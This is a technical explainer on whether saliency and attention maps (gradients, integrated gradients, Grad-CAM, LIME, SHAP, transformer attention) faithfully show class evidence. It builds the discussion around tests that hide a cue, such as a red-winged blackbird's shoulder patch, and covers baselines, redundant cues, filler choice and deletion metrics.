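# Do saliency and attention maps show class-relevant evidence? Testing explanations on images where the cue is absent

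## What do saliency and attention maps claim to show?

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a model's output. The model is usually an image classifier, a program (now almost always a neural network) that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list. People lay the map over the photograph as a heat map, bright where the scores are high, and read it as a record of what the classifier used to choose the label. An attention map looks similar, but its values are the weights that one of the network's layers uses to combine parts of its input.

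Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a male red-winged blackbird, a black bird with a red patch on the shoulder of each wing, and the heat map is brightest on the wing. A viewer would naturally conclude that the classifier identified the bird by its red patch. This can be tested with images where the patch is hidden, either because the bird has covered it with other feathers or because someone has painted it black in an image editor. If the classifier relied on the patch, its confidence in the species should fall, and the map should change too, since there are no red feathers left to mark. How the map should change depends on what its values measure, which differs greatly between the main methods.

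### Class scores

For an image $x$ the classifier computes one number $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, the class score, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A map can explain either a class's raw score or its probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, because a class's probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For example, a red patch might lower the crow score without changing the blackbird score. This would raise the blackbird probability, so a map of that probability would highlight the patch, but a map of the blackbird score would not.

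### Gradients, and gradients with a baseline

The oldest of the gradient maps asks how the score would respond if a pixel changed slightly. Near the photograph $x_0$ the network behaves approximately like a linear function, $S_c(x) \approx w^T x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel value at $x_0$. Back-propagation, the algorithm that also serves to train the network, computes all of $w$ in a single backward pass. A colour pixel has three values and so three derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of them in absolute size:

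$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

The result measures local sensitivity. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot, but its brightness does not show how much the pixel contributes to the current score. Taking the absolute value also removes the direction of the effect, so a wing pixel that would raise the score if it were redder looks the same as one that would lower it.

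The gap between sensitivity and contribution is easiest to see with money. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first supplied 105,000 of the final 115,000 and the second only 10,000. Those two amounts are what the method called gradient times input returns:

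$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each $R_i$ is an attribution, an importance score that an explanation method gives to an input feature. The score keeps its sign, so a pixel can count for or against the class.

In a linear model, these products add up to the whole score apart from a constant. A deep network is nonlinear, so its gradient at one point can be badly misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods above give $x$ no credit, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1. A network that classifies an image as a blackbird with high confidence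 may be in a flat region like this, where removing a little of the red has no effect on the output but removing all of it has a large one.

Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along the whole way up. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the thing to be explained, and the method travels in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph:

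$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class. In practice, a program blends the baseline into the photograph in 20 to 300 steps, takes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. In the one-variable case, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets its full credit of 1.

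The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. If the attributions for the wing's pixels sum to 0.2, the wing accounts for 0.2 of the difference in output between this photograph and the baseline. A sum of −0.2 means the wing lowered the output by that much.

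The attributions are therefore relative to the baseline, so the choice of baseline affects them. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline with a near-zero score and no signal in it. They recommend a black image for object recognition, while granting that an image of pure noise would also qualify. But the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline. With a black baseline, purely black feathers get an attribution of exactly zero, however heavily the network relies on their being black. Gradient times input likewise gives zero attribution to whatever colour the network's input coding represents as zero. A black image also removes the bird, branch and sky together, whereas the question about the wing patch compares a bird that has it with the same bird without it.

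### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps tend to be speckled. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for convolutional networks, gives up fine detail and works at the last convolutional layer. There the network holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps $A^k$, each of which records where in the image one learned pattern occurs, perhaps a beak or a stretch of barred plumage. The method first finds how strongly each feature map pushes the class score, by averaging the gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

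$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets everything below zero to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. For VGG, one of the networks in the paper, the grid is 14 by 14 cells. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a small wing patch may fill only one or two cells.

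A high value marks a place where patterns that favour the class are active. The values do not add up to the score and have no baseline. The map drops negative values because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the features with a positive influence on the class, and reasoned that negative regions probably belong to other categories in the picture. As a result, a plain black wing that counts against "red-winged blackbird" looks as blank on the map as the sky. The paper also describes a variant that reverses the sign of the gradient before averaging, which marks the regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the class.

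### Hiding parts of the image

Another family of methods needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered parts of the image and watched the classifier's output. A region's attribution is the class score with the region visible minus the score with it hidden, so it is positive if hiding the region lowers the score and negative if hiding it raises the score. This is close to the experiment with the painted wing, except that a grey square takes the place of plumage, and the result depends on the square's size and what else it covers.

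LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many regions in many combinations. A segmentation program first splits the photograph into superpixels, connected patches of similar colour. LIME then makes a large number of copies of the photograph, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and runs the classifier on all of them. In the last step it fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output $f(z)$ from a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, one for each visible superpixel and zero for each grey one. The fit minimises

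$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the altered copy and the original, so that copies close to the original count for more. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short.

The weight on the wing superpixel estimates how leaving the wing visible, rather than grey, affects the output for images close to this photograph. Weights can be positive or negative, but Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a user may wish to display only the superpixels with positive weight, which would hide the evidence against the class. They also concede that superpixel weights cannot explain some behaviour, such as that of a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", which does not depend on the presence of any one superpixel. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)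 cautions that the linear model is only a local approximation and can differ greatly from the network.

SHAP has a stricter rule for dividing the credit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took it from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a payoff among players. Let $F$ now be the set of all features (for an image, the superpixels) and $f(S)$ the output the model would be expected to give if it had only the features in $S$. The value of feature $i$ is

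$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the model's output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The values sum to the difference between the actual output and a base value, which is the model's average output when it has no features. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so practical versions use a sample of them. One of these, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with the weighting changed so that the solution gives Shapley values.

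SHAP and integrated gradients both produce signed contributions that sum to the right total, but they can divide that total differently. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller variable all along the path from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley rule gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, call the preference between the two methods somewhat subjective. What counts as a "contribution" therefore depends partly on convention, even when the arithmetic is exact.

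SHAP's missingness condition, as Lundberg and Lee call it, requires that a feature missing from the input receive an attribution of zero. The condition does not apply to a missing red patch, because the features are superpixels and the patch is not one of them. The superpixel showing the wing without its patch is still present in the photograph, so it can receive a positive or a negative value.

### Attention weights

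The methods so far explain a network from outside, after it has done its work. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, set them apart from attention models, which produce a map on the way to the answer. The best known are vision transformers. Such a network divides the photograph into square patches and represents each by a vector, and it adds one extra vector, the classification token, from which it finally reads off the class. In an attention layer the network computes a query $q$ for the token and a key for every patch, and compares them:

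$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{\mathrm{CLS}} K^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where the rows of $K$ are the keys and $d_k$ is their length. The layer then mixes content from the patches into the token in the proportions $a$. The usual attention map takes these proportions from the last layer and arranges them in the order of the patches.

An attention value is a mixing weight, so a weight of 0.3 on a wing patch means that 30 per cent of the mixture came from the vector at that position. By the last layer, that vector already contains information from other parts of the image. The weights are never negative, so they do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. The formula also does not include the class, so the maps for "blackbird" and "crow" are identical. Sundararajan and colleagues object that attention is only one of several routes by which an input can influence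 an output, and researchers still dispute whether attention explains a decision.

### A map that looks right and is wrong

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually uses, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to see. A heat map on the wing of a red-winged blackbird is plausible to anyone who knows the bird's markings, but that is not evidence that the model used the wing.

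Suppose that every blackbird in the training photographs perched among cattails and that no other species did. The network could then give a blackbird score of 4 to any picture with cattails and 0 to any picture without them, whatever the colour of the wing. Suppose also that the explanation method tends to highlight small, strongly coloured spots in any photograph, including the red patch on the wing. A birdwatcher would approve of this map, but it would be false because the score doesn't depend on the patch. A faithful map would highlight the cattails, and the birdwatcher might well blame the method for it. Ancona and colleagues warn of this bias, in which people favour explanations close to their expectations over methods that may reflect the network more accurately.

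Painting the patch black exposes the error. The score stays at 4, so the network was not using the patch, and the method highlighted the wing incorrectly. Looking at the original photograph does not reveal this, because it contains both the patch and the cattails.

An absence test checks an explanation on images in which a cue, a visible feature thought to identify the class, is missing, hidden or replaced. The tester has to read the model's score before the map, because the score shows independently of the map whether the model uses the cue. Many of the experiments use photographs from CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 bird species and labels their body parts and plumage, or images of artificial birds modelled on that collection.

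## What should a correct map show when the cue is missing?

The red patch of a red-winged blackbird can be missing from a photograph in four ways, and only some of them leave a place in the picture that a map could highlight.

### Four kinds of absence

The shoulder may be covered or outside the frame. If a leaf covers it, the pixels where the patch would have been show the leaf instead. A mark on those pixels shows how the leaf affects the score, and the leaf may itself be evidence, for instance of a woodland species. If the shoulder is outside the frame, no pixels correspond to the patch, so even a perfect method would have nowhere to mark its absence.

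The shoulder may also be in full view without any red on it. The map then has an obvious place to mark, because the plain black shoulder can count against "red-winged blackbird" or in favour of "crow". A mark there would still be ambiguous. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, point out that black pixels in natural images can carry meaning of their own, so the network may be responding to the presence of black or to the absence of red. Painting the shoulder blue would help to separate the two, because the score would change if the network was responding to black but not if it was responding only to the absence of red.

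Sometimes the missing cue is an added mark unrelated to the subject of the image. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a cancer centre that stamps a timestamp in the top-left corner of its X-rays, while a general hospital leaves its images clean. A clean corner is then evidence that the image came from the general hospital, where cancer is rarer. A correct map can highlight that corner as long as the stamp always goes there. If the stamp could appear anywhere, its absence would be a property of the whole image.

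Zhou and colleagues turn this into a rule for scoring maps. Suppose a watermark sits on the top edge of every positive image and on the bottom edge of every negative one. A network can recognise the negatives by their empty top edge, so a map that marks the top edge of a negative image may be right. If $\phi_l(x)$ is the set of pixels that watermark $l$ would change in image $x$, the region where attribution is legitimate is the union over all the watermarks,

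$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x),$$

which they call the joint effective region. An evaluation that accepts only the watermark actually in the image would count a correct map as wrong.

Finally, the whole class may be absent. Most methods can produce a map for "red-winged blackbird" on a photograph of a crow or a sailing boat. Such a photograph has no particular place where the blackbird should have been, but a signed map can mark anything in it that lowers the blackbird score. Hesse and colleagues define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation, and they found that trained networks encode absences in this way. For example, if a spaniel's snout lowers the score for "Irish setter", the lack of such a snout is part of the evidence for a setter. A map of a setter photograph can't mark the snout, because the photograph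 doesn't contain one. The snout can appear, with a negative attribution, only on a setter map computed for a photograph of a spaniel.

### One score, several correct maps

Even where there is a place to mark, methods can disagree about the mark without any of them making a mistake. Let $c$ be 1 if the red patch is in the image and 0 if it is not, and let the score for "crow" be

$$S(c) = 1 - 2c.$$

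The score is 1 for a bird without the patch and −1 for a bird with it, so the model plainly relies on the cue. For an image without the patch, $c = 0$, the methods return these values for $c$:

| Method | Value at $c = 0$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 |
| Gradient without its sign | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 × (−2) = 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $c = 0$ | (0 − 0) × (−2) = 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline $c = 0.5$ | (0 − 0.5) × (−2) = +1 |
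| Integrated gradients, baseline $c = 1$ | (0 − 1) × (−2) = +2 |

The gradient shows that adding red would lower the crow score. Gradient times input is zero because it multiplies that slope by the amount of red in the image, which is zero. Integrated gradients gives the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. The difference is 0 if the baseline also lacks the patch, and 1 if the baseline is halfway between patch and no patch. For the same model and image, the map can therefore be blank or show a positive mark, depending on the user's choice of baseline.

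Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that gradient times input implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. They advise users to choose a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For a bird without the patch, that baseline is a bird that has one. Under an axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, the map must give that feature a non-zero attribution. With a baseline of $c = 0$, the input and the baseline do not differ, so the axiom does not apply.

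A real network has to compute $c$ from pixels, so the gradient can be zero for another reason. By the chain rule, the gradient for pixel $i$ is $-2\,\partial c/\partial x_i$. If the network's detector for the patch stays at zero until a fair amount of red appears, then $\partial c/\partial x_i$ is zero on a plain black wing and the gradient map is blank there. Integrated gradients with a black baseline is also blank there, since black feathers match the baseline. But if the baseline is the same photograph with a red patch painted in, only the shoulder pixels differ, and their attributions must add up to $S(0) - S(1) = 2$.

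### What SHAP means by a missing feature

SHAP's missingness condition does not require a blank map here, since the superpixel with the black shoulder is still in the photograph. Lundberg and Lee state the condition in terms of simplified inputs $x'_i$, each of them one or zero. For an image, a one leaves a superpixel as it was and a zero replaces it with an average of the neighbouring pixels. The condition is

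$$x'_i = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0.$$

In the photograph being explained, every $x'_i$ is one, so the condition never applies. But if the features in a text model are words, a word that does not occur in the document has $x'_i = 0$ and gets no credit.

SHAP can also be applied to the worked example. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee derive $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $E[x_i]$ its average over the data. With $w = -2$ and $c = 0$, the absent patch receives a credit of $2E[c]$, which is +1 if half the birds in the data have the patch and +0.2 if one in ten has it. This nonzero credit does not violate missingness, because $c = 0$ is a known value of the feature. A simplified input of zero would mean that the explanation treats $c$ as unknown and averages over its possible values.

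SHAP values for superpixels depend on what replaces a hidden superpixel. If the replacement is the average colour of its neighbours, hiding a black shoulder barely changes the image, because the surrounding feathers are mostly black too. The shoulder's SHAP value will then be close to zero even if the network relies heavily on the lack of red, because the calculation never compares the black shoulder with a red one.

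### Reading the score and the map together

In the simplest absence test, the tester makes a map of a photograph that contains the cue, removes the cue, and runs the classifier again. There are four possible outcomes:

| Score after removal | Map of the original photograph | Most direct reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Marks the cue | The map agrees with the model | The edit moved the score by adding something new |
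| Changes | Does not mark the cue | The map missed a cue that the model uses | The edit moved the score, or the method does not display this kind of effect |
| Does not change | Marks the cue | The map marked a cue that the model does not use | Another cue is enough on its own |
| Does not change | Does not mark the cue | The map agrees with the model | Another cue is enough on its own, and the map missed this one |

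*Bayes-TrEx* (2020) gives one example in which the map agrees with the classifier's score and one in which it appears to disagree. In the first, a classifier labelled a computer-drawn scene of three cylinders and two spheres as containing one cube, with 93.5 per cent confidence. The SmoothGrad map, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, was brightest on a red metal cylinder. Removing that cylinder cut the confidence to 29.0 per cent, a larger drop than removing any other single object caused. In the second scene, the map mainly highlighted a red cone and a blue cylinder, but removing either one did not change the prediction. *Bayes-TrEx* counts this as a failure of SmoothGrad. It may be one, but removing one object at a time cannot show that, because either object alone might have been enough to produce the prediction. The score could also have changed without changing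 the prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues doubted empirical tests of this sort because no technique they could think of separated artefacts of the edited image from faults in the model or the method. Checking the score before the map removes part of that difficulty, but it doesn't remove the effect of the edit itself or the problem of redundancy.

### When either of two cues is enough

Shrikumar and colleagues draw a tiny network that shows the redundancy problem. Its output amounts to

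$$y = \min(1,\; i_1 + i_2).$$

Let $i_1$ stand for the red patch and $i_2$ for cattails in the background, and suppose a photograph contains both. The output is 1. It stays at 1 if either cue is removed and drops to 0 only if both are. The gradient is zero for both cues because the output is flat at this point. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each cue one half, and so does the Shapley rule.

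Integrated gradients correctly marks the patch, because the two cues together raised the output from 0 to 1 and play identical roles. But a tester who removes only the patch would see no change in the score and conclude that the mark was false. The blackbird network whose score stayed at 4 after someone painted the patch black was built not to use the patch. The unchanged score alone does not distinguish that network from one that responds to either cue. The remedy is to remove the patch from photographs that have no cattails, or to remove both cues at once.

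Zhou and colleagues note that the same flaw affects a popular way of grading maps, which is to delete the highest-scoring features one by one and measure how the prediction changes. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, the one deleted first is counted as useless. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) makes a related objection to the deletion score, which rewards a map if the class score falls quickly as the pixels brightest in the map are removed. The score relies on the assumption that an image contains only one explanation, so a map does worse if it also highlights a second sufficient region.

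Many photographs contain more than one set of regions that is enough on its own for a classifier to recognise the image. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports a search of 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The search divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence. About 30 per cent of the images had more than one such set, counting sets as different if they shared at most one patch. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) shows a goldfinch that a network recognises with high confidence from any of several small regions, while two ordinary saliency maps of the same photograph each give only a limited account of how the network recognises it.

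When an image contains redundant evidence, the correct map also depends on which region it is meant to show. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) distinguishes the smallest region that is sufficient for a confident classification from the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region contains a single seal, whereas the region to remove must cover all the evidence for seals. A map that leaves the other seals blank is therefore correct only if it is meant to show the sufficient region.

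### A model that never used the cue

A model can make its decisions without using a cue that perfectly identifies the class. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) illustrates this with a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another only the right, and they are equally accurate. A faithful map for the classifier that uses the left copy leaves the right half blank, even though the right half contains enough to identify the class. This follows from a second axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, which requires zero attribution to any variable that the output does not depend on.

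*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues more generally that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It proposes averaging the attributions over many trained models, which evens out the credit between interchangeable features. However, the average is less informative about any one model, and an absence test evaluates a single model.

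A tester cannot assume that a network uses a cue just because the cue predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues checked this on an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, in which the background always matched the label and the correct map was supposed to mark only the background. A network trained on these images was highly accurate when shown the animal alone, the background alone or both.

Their own procedure forces the network to use the cue. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so that a network using only the original content has an expected accuracy of at most

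$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r).$$

At $r = 0.5$ this is no better than chance. They then add a watermark to the images that now carry the positive label, and train the network. If its accuracy on a large test set is clearly above $p^*$, it must be using the watermark. This test doesn't require a map, but it does not show whether the network detects the watermark on positive images, its absence on negative ones, or both.

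A model can rely on a region that is not itself evidence for the class. Suppose the brightness of the sky is unrelated to a bird's species, but the network uses it to correct the wing's colour for lighting. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give suppressors non-zero importance. Darkening the sky might change the score, and a map that marked the sky would be faithful to the model, even though the sky alone provides no information about the species.

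### Can the map replace the test?

A tester still needs the edited photograph, because the map alone does not reliably show how the score would respond. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, an attribution divides up a prediction relative to a chosen reference, whereas a causal effect is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the two can differ widely.

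Their theorems concern methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is the property already familiar from integrated gradients, with the model's average output standing in if the baseline contains many images. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The user wants to know how the output behaves as one feature $j$ moves within a small distance $\delta$ of its present value, and has two hypotheses, for example that the output stays flat and that it varies. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model that fits the hypothesis. For any decision rule that uses only the attributions,

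$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin reaches 0.5 on both, which is already the best trade-off that this inequality allows.

An example with one variable shows why. Let $r$ be the redness of the shoulder, take a photograph with $r = 0$ and a baseline with $r = 0.5$, and consider three networks that each give the photograph a score of 1. Network A's score falls steadily to 0 at the baseline. Network B's score stays at 1 until $r = 0.1$ and then falls to 0 at the baseline. Network C's score matches A's until $r = 0.1$, where it is 0.8, and then climbs back to 1 at the baseline. By completeness, the attribution is the score at $r = 0$ minus the score at $r = 0.5$, so it is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A and B have the same attribution, but adding a little red to the photograph lowers only A's score. It lowers C's score by the same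 amount as A's, even though C's attribution is 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model in the class has both.

The result assumes that the feature can vary around its present value, with some of the baseline lying outside the small neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which moderately sized neural networks can do. Bilodeau and colleagues regard a black baseline as far enough from any image of interest. A black shoulder is an exception, but integrated gradients is no help there because it returns zero whatever the network does.

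The theorem does not cover every map or every question. The plain gradient is not a complete method, and it correctly measures local sensitivity for sufficiently small changes. Grad-CAM and attention maps are not complete either, so the theorem does not apply to them, but that is not evidence in their favour. The theorem also describes the worst case over all models in the class, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. Bilodeau and colleagues looked for signs of this on three sets of small images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. They trained ten networks on each set and tested whether attributions could identify the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP, integrated gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. These trials varied single pixels by small amounts, so they are weaker evidence about a cue the size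 of a wing patch. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which needs only one group of correlated features, and a positive result for methods that attribute to groups of features rather than single ones.

What Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to query the model directly. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, a test that tries $n$ random values within $\delta$ and looks for a change of at least $\varepsilon$ never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

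$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

This can take many evaluations. For a ten-pixel watermark, they estimate roughly 20,000 to exceed 90 per cent sensitivity, and they leave open how to get such guarantees with less computation. An absence test needs far fewer evaluations because it measures the effect of only one change, removing the patch from the shoulder image.

### When a blank counts against a map

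A tester can therefore call a map wrong for leaving a plain black shoulder blank only if the tester knows that the model relies on the patch or its absence, and the method is supposed to show that reliance. The tester can learn what the model relies on from its score or from a training set like that of Zhou and colleagues. Whether the method should mark the shoulder depends on how the method is defined. Grad-CAM for the blackbird class and integrated gradients with a black baseline both leave it blank by design.

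Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, argues that method, model and task interact, so even a genuine failure on one check does not show that a method is invalid in general. Suppose the crow score differs by 2 between a photograph of a plain wing and the same photograph with a red patch on the shoulder, and the user takes the red-patched photograph as the baseline for integrated gradients. The attributions on the shoulder then have to add up to 2, so a blank shoulder would be a clear failure, and the program must have computed the map incorrectly.

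## How can a cue be removed from an image without adding a new one?

Every pixel must have a value, so removing the red patch from a blackbird means replacing it with something else. The replacement may itself be evidence. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* gives the example of a region painted plain green, which may count as evidence of grass and so raise the scores of classes often photographed on grass, such as giraffes. The edited image may also look unlike anything in the training data. If the blackbird score then falls, the cause could be the missing red, the replacement, or the image's difference from the training data.

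### Masks, blur and invented plumage

Most ways of hiding part of an image fit one formula. Let $X$ be the photograph, $M$ a mask that is 1 where the photograph stays and 0 where it goes, and $A$ a replacement image. The edited image is

$$E = M \odot X + (1-M) \odot A,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The methods differ mainly in $A$, which may be black, grey, a blurred copy of the photograph, or noise.

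Removed regions are often filled with black, but this badly distorts a model's predictions. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. With half of each image blacked out, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network's prediction often changed even when the squares covered the least relevant parts of the picture. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were mostly unrelated to the subject.

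LIME makes its maps by hiding regions, so the choice of filler affects the maps as well as the tests. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different filler colours, the top-ranked regions for different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. They then blacked out the top-ranked regions of four explanations: the network's own, one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. All four changed the network's predictions at about the same rate, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

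A vision transformer doesn't need filler. It tags each patch with its position and can run on an incomplete set, so the tester can leave some patches out. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer treated this way kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and that its LIME maps clearly outperformed random ones. But the positions of the remaining patches still reveal the shape of the gap. Leaving patches out also removes the bird's whole shoulder, whereas the absence test needs a bird with a plain black shoulder.

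For convolutional networks, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) proposes layer masking, which carries the mask through the network and ignores the hidden pixels at each layer. ResNet-50 performs much better with layer masking than with black or grey filler. The paper also reports that removing random squares lowered accuracy faster than removing the most salient squares first, which suggests that scattered holes can reduce accuracy more than losing the object does.

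Blurring a cue avoids adding a large block of new colour, but it removes only fine detail. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* notes that blurring leaves much of the evidence in pictures of seashores or mountains, which are mostly broad areas of colour. Blurring a wing patch would similarly leave a reddish smear. Blur works better for removing a fine texture, such as barred plumage.

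The outline of the mask can also carry evidence. In one example from the same paper, a mask found by optimisation alters a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier no longer recognises the cat. This danger arises when an algorithm searches for the most damaging mask, and a tester can avoid it by fixing the region in advance, for example the shoulder.

Inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible content, keeps the picture more realistic. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, note that it reduces the mismatch with the training images but doesn't remove it. The tester also doesn't choose what fills the gap. If the red shoulder patch is cut out of a picture of a blackbird, a model that has learned what blackbirds look like may well paint it back in.

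### Do deletion scores give consistent answers?

The choice of filler also affects the deletion scores that researchers use to grade whole explanation methods. One common version replaces a map's top-ranked pixels one after another and averages the loss of confidence, so a high value counts in the map's favour:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big) \right\rangle$$

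Here $f$ is the probability of the originally predicted class, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether such scores are reliable. They used one convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs in ten classes, and scored four map methods plus an edge detector, which does not use the network. Gradient times input ranked first when the filler was the dataset's average colour, but SHAP ranked first when the filler was random colours.

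They also ran the procedure in reverse, replacing the lowest-ranked pixels first. With a good map, this should reduce the network's confidence only slightly. Gradient times input now came last, and the edge detector was among the best. Tomsett and colleagues think this order favours maps that resemble edge detection, because these maps rank large areas of even colour low, and replacing such areas with an average colour destroys little information.

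The ranking of the methods also varied from image to image. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement: it is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable, and the highest that Tomsett and colleagues found was 0.48. A method with a good average score may therefore still produce a poor map for a particular image. They studied a single network and present the results as proof only that these scores can fail.

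A test that removes one chosen cue depends on what replaces it, though not on a ranking of pixels. The tester can at least try several fillers. If the blackbird score falls by a similar amount whether the shoulder is black, brown or grey, the particular colour is unlikely to have caused the drop.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", trains new networks on images with pixels removed, so that they can learn to ignore whatever replaces those pixels. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) computed a map for every training and test image. They replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. A better map should lead to a larger drop in accuracy.

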